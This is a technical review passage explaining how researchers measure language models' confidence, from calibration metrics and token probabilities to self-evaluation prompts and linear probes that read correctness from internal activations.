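# Internal Uncertainty Signals and Stated Confidence in Language Models

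## How a language model's confidence is measured

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, it gives a figure. Researchers can also estimate whether the answer is right by training a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally while producing it. The two estimates often disagree. A model may state 95% confidence in an answer that the classifier rates as probably wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder disagreement across many forecasts by a model trained to predict news events. The forecasts to which the model gave a confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, while a classifier trained on its internal state gave figures close to the real frequencies. Such a model seems to contain information about its own reliability that its stated confidence leaves out. Whether the model has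 access to that information, in the sense that internalist philosophers require of whatever justifies a belief, depends partly on what each of these numbers measures.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) write the activation vector for layer $l$ and token $t$ as $h_{l,t}$. A model has no single internal state. One with 30 layers that reads and writes a total of 100 tokens computes 3,000 activations, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine. The activation at a token depends only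 on that token and the ones before it.

After the last layer, the model turns the current activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called token probabilities. The program can then pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. The program divides all scores by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and a higher one makes them more even.

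A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activations. Older measures of confidence use only the model's final output.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. One is calibration, the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers to which a model attaches 0.7, seven in ten should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of answers in it:

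$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use this form with ten equal-width bins in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

The other property is discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

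Suppose that a model has given ten answers, of which six are right, and that three reporters attach confidence to them.

| Reporter | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Reporter A is overconfident by 0.3 overall. Reporter B's confidence is 0.05 too low on its six right answers and 0.85 too high on its four wrong ones, so its average error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Reporter C is perfectly calibrated. B has the largest error, but only its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In all 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, B gives the right answer higher confidence, while A and C give both answers the same confidence.

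B's confidences perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but B has the worst calibration of the three. Anyone who has learnt from past cases what its two numbers mean can replace 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0, which reduces the ECE to zero. Lowering A's 0.9 to 0.6 also fixes its calibration, but turns it into C, which is useless for deciding which answer to trust. Sarfati and colleagues point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so relabelling that preserves the order does not change it. ECE therefore does not distinguish an overconfident model that lacks information about its errors, like A, from one that has the information but reports it with miscalibrated numbers, like B.

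The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Both kinds of failure raise the score, so lower is better. C still scores better than B here, but relabeling B reduces its score to zero. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, B's two labels share a bin and its ECE drops to 0.31. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

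Real models can behave like Reporter C. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After an adjustment for calibration, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, about half the 0.068 for agreement among repeated samples. Its error was low because it stayed near the average, never rising above 0.50 in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution, a measure of how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, and a better Brier score.

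### Token probability

The cheapest measure asks nothing extra of the model. It answers, and the researcher reads off the probability that it assigned to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens the probabilities multiply, which is to say that their logarithms add:

$$\log P(a\mid q)=\sum_i \log P(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

A long answer gets a low probability just because it is long, so researchers often average over the tokens. The result still depends a good deal on which tokens they count. Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.60 when they averaged the token scores over the whole response. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when they used the lowest score among only the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

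A more basic problem is that token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may be improbable even if the claim is beyond doubt. For example, a model divides probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though both give the same answer.

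Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the model only has to output the letter of an option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their largest model was well calibrated across a wide range of tasks in this format, and that calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the listed answers is apparently easier for the model than rating each one on its own.

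These were base models, trained only to predict text. Developers train chat models further on sample replies and human ratings, which worsens the calibration of their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six recent open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, the further training raised accuracy by about five percentage points and ECE by 0.16. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. At least some of this miscalibration is like reporter B's. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human ratings was badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5, which amounts to relabelling its probabilities, largely corrected the problem on three separate tests.

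### Agreement among repeated samples

Researchers can avoid the wording problem by running the model many times. They ask the same question, say, ten times with random sampling turned on, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of the ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. A variant called semantic entropy uses the shares of all the groups. It equals $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of group $k$, and is zero when all the samples agree. Another language model often does the grouping, because simple string comparison can't match "the FBI" to "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

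Confidence measured by agreement between repeated answers can fall as the sampling temperature rises, even if accuracy barely changes. Sarfati and colleagues ran their forecasting model ten times on each of 296 questions at a series of temperatures. Average agreement fell from 66% to 30% as they raised the temperature to about 1.6, while accuracy stayed near 37%.

Agreement among samples measures how stable an answer is, and a model may give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used agreement among ten samples from ChatGPT as its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Agreement can also be low when the answers are correct, because some questions have many good answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 samples per question and computed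 the entropy of the raw text, without grouping answers by meaning. For programming problems, this entropy predicted success less well as the models grew larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that worked.

### Self-evaluation: P(True) and P(IK)

Another approach is to show the model its answer and ask about it. The classic study is by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They worked with four models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and did nearly all of the work on base models. Their results come from that generation of systems.

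To measure P(True), the researchers first sample the model's answer to a question at temperature 1. They then write a new prompt that repeats the question, gives the model's answer after the words "Proposed Answer", asks "Is the proposed answer:" with the options (A) True and (B) False, and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option (A). It is also a token probability, but the token represents a judgment of whether the answer is true, so the number of ways to phrase the answer no longer matters.

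On trivia, arithmetic, missing-word puzzles, school mathematics and programming, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model gave more than a 0.5 probability of being correct were right far more often than its answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. With a fixed generic prompt, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably but were poorly calibrated, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples from the same task corrected this. The examples mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC, so the model could already mostly rank right answers above wrong ones, and the examples helped it assign suitable probabilities. Showing the model five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them helped clearly on short answers and less on long ones.

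Kadavath and colleagues also found that answers sampled from smaller models were easier to classify as valid or invalid than answers from larger ones, regardless of the size of the model classifying them. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. They added that a base model has no explicit way to distinguish text it generated from text someone else supplied. A chat model does, because the conversation format marks who wrote what. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn, P(True) was 0.16 higher on average in the assistant's turn, and calibration was worse there.

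In later studies, P(True) has had mixed success at detecting errors. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73 for two chat models of seven and eight billion parameters, but on a mathematics set the smaller one scored 0.48, which is no better than guessing. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 across three models on questions about tables. For one of them, Gemini, asking for a percentage raised the score from 0.51 to 0.81. Whether P(True) is better calibrated than token probability seems to depend on the model. On a set of science questions in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-evaluation halved the ECE of Phi-2, from 0.13 to 0.06, but more than doubled that of a small Qwen model, from 0.12 to 0.27. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a self-evaluation prompt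 cut the rate of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7 but barely changed ECE, which fell from 0.357 to 0.340. P(True) is still useful in some settings. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues it ranked correct answers well, and that it hardly moved when the user repeated the question or agreed, but did move when the user suggested a wrong alternative.

P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which is a fact about the world. Kadavath and colleagues also wanted to measure the model's own state of knowledge before it had proposed any answer, and called this measure P(IK), the probability that "I know". They added a value head, an extra output that turns the activation at the last token of the question into a probability. To create training labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times at temperature 1 and checked the results. A question with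 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the training data 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so that the head would learn to output about two thirds. They trained the whole model along with the head, whereas a probe leaves the model frozen, so a successful P(IK) head may rely in part on features that its training created.

The label also isn't quite a measure of knowledge. The researchers credit Owain Evans, who co-wrote Lin's paper, with a counterexample. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random is right about three times in four.

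The head performed well on new trivia questions and was well calibrated. The main question was whether a head trained only on trivia would also work on other kinds of task. The figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the training included GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
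|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained head transferred only partially. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well but its probabilities were miscalibrated, as with reporter B. It failed on LAMBADA, where it gave low scores to nearly every question even though the model could answer many of them. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by outputting 0.5 every time. Training the head on LAMBADA itself fixed the problem, but that doesn't demonstrate transfer.

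The head was trained only on bare questions, but it did generalize in a subtler way to questions accompanied by other text. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints for solving math problems also raised P(IK), good hints more than misleading ones, while hints from a different problem lowered it.

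P(IK) is partly specific to the model, rather than just a measure of how hard a question is for anyone, but the model-specific difference was only about six percentage points in a test by Kadavath and colleagues. They compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. For model B, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. They then trained each model to predict which questions the other got right. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's results equally well.

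Later work has not strengthened the case. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained large models to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly, a more general version of P(IK). Llama3-70B predicted its own success on MMLU with 77.6% accuracy, and an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The predictors also transferred well between models and less well between datasets, much as in 2022. However, in *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of frozen models at the end of trivia questions, and the probes predicted success on several other sets of factual questions. Some of what P(IK) captured therefore exists in models without special training.

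The meaning of P(IK) has since changed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues called that share the "ground truth" P(IK), which the head is supposed to predict.

### Stated confidence

The last measure, stated confidence, is the one ordinary users see. Someone asks the model how sure it is, and it replies with a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely". The measure comes from the content of the reply, not its probability. A model that assigned a probability of only 0.3 to the token "90" and happened to output it would still have a stated confidence of 90%. The method does not require access to probabilities or activations, so it works on any model that produces text.

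Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could learn to state its confidence in its answers. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's difficulties with it differ from people's, so the model could not succeed by copying how people express doubt. Each training example paired a question and GPT-3's answer with a confidence level, which was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type. This method is crude, because it could assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100 if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. They trained the model on addition and subtraction and tested it on other material.

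On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, stated confidence outperformed both alternatives, with a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms) against 37.4 for token probability and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, against 10.4 for token probability and 15.3 for a constant guess. Lin and colleagues fairly describe the model as moderately calibrated under a change of task, but the multiplication and division results give no sign that its stated confidence was more informative than a constant guess.

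A year later, Tian and colleagues tested whether five chat models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2) could state their confidence accurately without special training. The questions covered trivia, science and common misconceptions. In the simplest version, the model gives its best guess and the probability that it is correct. In others, it gives two or four guesses with a probability for each, or expresses its confidence with a phrase from a list. The researchers converted each phrase to a number using either the probabilities that 123 people had assigned to it in a survey or the accuracy of answers given with that phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on trivia, ECE was 0.140 with agreement among ten samples, 0.164 with P(True) and 0.068 with a stated probability. Asking for several guesses reduced the error further, most of all on the science questions, where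 ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Reasoning step by step before stating the probability did not help.

The paper's well-known conclusion is that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. But most of the models did not expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples, which means the comparison is really between stated confidence and agreement among samples. The gain on the trivia and science questions was also mainly in calibration. To test ranking, they measured how accurate the models were when they answered only the questions of highest confidence. The two methods were nearly level for ChatGPT (0.879 for one stated guess and 0.869 for sampling on trivia, 0.744 and 0.752 on science), while stated confidence was clearly worse for the first Claude (0.839 against 0.915 on trivia). On the misconception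 questions, stated confidence scored clearly higher on this measure for four of the five models (0.545 against 0.418 for ChatGPT, 0.622 against 0.462 for GPT-4). Across the three sets, asking for a number improved calibration more consistently than ranking.

Stated confidence is not always better calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six chat models to rate every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, the stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) for all six models. For the larger Llama 3.1, the ECE was 0.41 for stated percentages and 0.11 for P(True). Stated confidence also depends on the form of the request. When Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five verbal labels, the two sets of replies had a rank correlation of only 0.13.

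## Reading correctness from a model's activations

Like the P(IK) head, a probe learns from labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The model stays frozen while the probe trains, so any signal the probe detects was already in the activations.

### How researchers train a probe

The recipe has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer them.
2. Compare each of the model's answers with the known one, and label it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
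3. Record the activation $h$ at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. Find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ with which the formula below best predicts the labels.
5. Test the fitted formula on questions that played no part in the fitting.

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 0 gives $p=0.5$, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting usually means minimising the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i[z_i\log p_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)]$, where $z_i$ is the label of answer $i$. The penalty is large when $p_i$ is near 1 for a wrong answer or near 0 for a right one.

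The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers call this a linear probe. Some use a small neural network instead, which can pick up more complicated patterns. A linear probe is easier to interpret because it does little computation of its own. If it succeeds, the activations already contained the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

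The labels depend on the model, since one model may get a question right that another gets wrong. Step 3 leaves a lot of freedom, and trying every layer and reporting the best test score would overstate the result. Orgad and colleagues therefore choose the layer on a separate validation set. They also drop questions the model refuses to answer, because a detector could classify those too easily.

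### Statements shown to the model and answers it gives

Researchers have applied this recipe to two targets, and they often treat results about one as evidence about the other. In many early studies, the model reads a statement written by the researcher, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", and the probe predicts whether the statement is true. In the recipe above, the model writes the answer and the probe predicts whether that answer is right.

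A probe could judge statements well but the model's own answers badly. A competent model would almost never write that Hanoi is in Poland, whereas its own mistakes are claims it gave enough probability to generate. If it learned a false belief from its training text, its activations may look the same as they do for a true one. Kadavath and colleagues found a version of this problem, in which a model's own answers were harder to judge than those of smaller models. Conversely, a probe trained on the model's answers might rely on signs that the model was guessing, which don't help it judge statements the model only reads.

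Although confidence in an answer is about whether the answer is correct, studies of statements are still relevant because most arguments about what probes detect began with them.

### The early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Despite the title, the models read these statements rather than generating them. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the probe as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers of two models with about seven billion parameters each. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic. *LUMOS*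 (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question joined to each option and picking the option with the highest score.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They used the same six topics and tested the probes on each topic after leaving it out of training. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%, depending on the topic and the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

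A few months before Azaria and Mitchell, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had published a method that needs no labels at all. They were worried about questions to which people don't know the answer, where nobody can supply labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. From a question such as "Are cats mammals?" they make two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No", and record the model's activation for each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last. Finally they fit a linear probe $p$ that minimises this loss over $n$ pairs:

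$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\underbrace{\bigl[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Bigr)$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term stops the probe from meeting that condition by outputting 0.5 for everything. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the fitting pushes the probe towards extreme values however certain the model is, so its output can't serve as a calibrated confidence. The loss also stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

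The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had seen most of the data in training. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one option. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. The result that attracted the most attention came from UnifiedQA. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples mostly did not reduce the other models' accuracy, so this is a single case of outputs getting worse while the activations stay informative.

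Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a single direction separates true from false across topics and sentence forms. They used simple statements, such as that a city is in a country or that one number is larger than another, so that the model would almost certainly have learned whether they were true. To find which activations to study, they used patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run. They gave the model labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Patching at three places affected whether the model output "TRUE" or "FALSE": the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the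 activations at the end of the statement stored whether it was true. When they plotted these activations for the larger models along the two directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements in a given set formed separate clusters.

They also proposed a simpler way to find the direction, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit the formula above, can tilt $w$ away from the direction that represents truth because this reduces interference from another feature. The difference of averages classified statements about as well as logistic regression, and shifting activations along it had more effect on the model's output.

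*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible mechanism by which training to predict text could produce such a direction. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to occur near other true ones and false statements near other false ones, so a network that can tell them apart predicts later text better. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learnt to separate true from false much later. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

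### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers. They used four models, the base and chat versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, and ten datasets that cover trivia, questions that combine several facts, film roles, mathematics, sentiment and common-sense reasoning. Earlier studies had often limited the model to a very short answer, but Orgad and colleagues let it write freely. They then had to decide which token to probe, since a reply may give the answer early and go on to other details.

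The exact answer tokens are those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. Another language model identifies them. Probes at these tokens outperformed probes at all other tokens. The signal was consistently strong at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and weakened as the reply began. It peaked at the exact answer tokens, then rose again to a lower peak near the end of the reply. Middle and later layers usually gave the best results. The table compares AUROCs for the two chat models on three of the datasets, using the best variant of token probability and P(True) in each case. Winobias tests how a model resolves pronouns in sentences that invite gender stereotypes.

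| Model and dataset | Token probability | P(True) | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
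| Llama, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. On trivia with Mistral, a probe at the last token of the reply (0.71) did worse than the best token-probability score (0.75), while a probe at the answer token reached 0.85. A probe at the end of the question roughly measures P(IK), because it can't depend on which answer the model then writes. If the model sometimes answers a question correctly and sometimes incorrectly, that probe gives both answers the same score.

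The probe's gain over token probability depends on the task. It is more than 0.3 on Winobias for both models but only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while token probability and P(True) use no labels. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore reflect what it learnt about that dataset. Testing the probe on a different dataset is one way to check this.

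### Transfer to other tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. On those nine, the probe rarely beat the best score computed from the output token probabilities, and subtracting that score's AUROC on the same dataset from the probe's left little. Most of the probes' AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for one general signal of correctness. The researchers counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, which makes some transfer almost certain to appear.

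Probes did transfer between datasets that call for similar skills, both among those of factual questions and among those of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. Consistent with this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes reading activations at the end of a question carried over from trivia to other factual questions. Probes also transferred better from trivia to mathematics than from mathematics to trivia, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

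Anyone who wants a working error detector can train it on the task in question. The result is a bigger problem for the idea that a model has a general representation of whether its answers are correct. If it had one, the same $w$ should work for both sums and dates.

### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes trained on statements could fail on a much smaller change. They negated statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative statements correctly classified 37% to 41% of the negated scientific facts, clearly worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative originals of the test statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

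Accuracy below 50% is informative because a probe that could not distinguish true negated sentences from false ones would score about 50%. A probe that detected whether two ideas go together, such as the earth and orbiting the sun, would classify "The earth does not orbit the sun" as true and misclassify most other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark call this kind of feature "close association". It correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones.

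CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on pairs of statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learnt to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss, even though the researchers had subtracted the group averages to prevent this.

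They argue that better normalisation would not solve the underlying problem. Take any property $P$ of sentences, such as being commonly believed. For every sentence $x$,

$$\Pr(x\wedge P(x))+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P(x))=1$$

A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as one that detects truth, so a loss that rewards only consistency doesn't distinguish between them. Labels are of limited help because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be verifiable, widely accepted and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe could learn to detect truth combined with any of these properties and still score well on every available test.

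Researchers who train probes have responded to the part of this criticism that concerns negation. Marks and Tegmark trained on statements together with their negations, so that a feature like close association would cancel out. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that linear classifiers trained on both kinds of sentence about one topic generalise to other topics and to new sentence forms, while those trained only on affirmative sentences fail on negations. Marks and Tegmark also address the concern that probes merely detect likely text. In their affirmative statements about cities, truth correlates with the probability the model assigns to the text at 0.85. In the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still rates France the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. A probe that detected only how likely the text is could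 therefore not classify both sets well.

The results also depend on model size and layer. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate true from false in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion version they share a direction. In the 13-billion version, the directions for city statements and their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular, and align in later layers. Levinstein and Herrmann examined only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, while Marks and Tegmark worked mainly with layers nearer the middle, so part of their disagreement may come from the choice of layers. These differences don't resolve the more general argument. Adding negations to the training data rules out one alternative to truth, but not "true and commonly believed". Ruling that out would require true statements that are not commonly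 believed but that the model still represents as true.

### Stored associations and true answers

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most specific alternative to the view that probes detect truth in a model's own answers. It proposes that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored about the subject. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text. Because of this association, the model correctly completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but also wrongly gives Chicago as the city of his birth. A probe that detects recall should not be able to distinguish these two answers.

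To test this, the researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and divided the wrong answers by whether they seemed to rest on an association with the sentence's subject. They blocked the tokens that name the subject from passing information to later tokens through attention, then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated when the change was larger than the average for right answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, alongside 3,506 right answers.

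A probe on the final token's activation separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. Token probability scored 0.86 and 0.49 on the same comparisons. The results for a Mistral model were similar. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and right answers comes from how the answers were sorted, since both are defined as depending on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the activations of the subject's tokens and of the last token. Both sets of activations mattered about as much for associated errors as for right answers, and less for unassociated errors.

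Orgad and colleagues found a related result using a different method. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of those answers from a single reply. The probes were good at detecting questions on which the model gave many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but much weaker at detecting those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A mistake the model makes every time presumably comes from something it has stored.

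Recall is still a good guide to correctness on average, because unassociated errors made up 84% of all errors in the Llama data. It is less reliable for popular subjects, which people may be most likely to ask about. Associated errors made up about 1% of errors on the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers, but nearly 30% on those with the most. A probe that has learnt to recognise recall will classify associated errors as correct.

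An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, however, and token probability gave no useful signal on the same errors. So the activations contain some information about correctness beyond recall. Cheang and colleagues read only the last layer at the final token, while Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in earlier layers and at the answer tokens. A probe placed there might do somewhat better on associated errors, but it would have to improve much more to be reliable.

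### Signals from the question and from the answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, also find that the signal depends on what the model has stored, but they trace it to two sources. Using 12 models and four sets of factual questions, they trained probes on activations at the answer, then blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They call the signal question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it did not.

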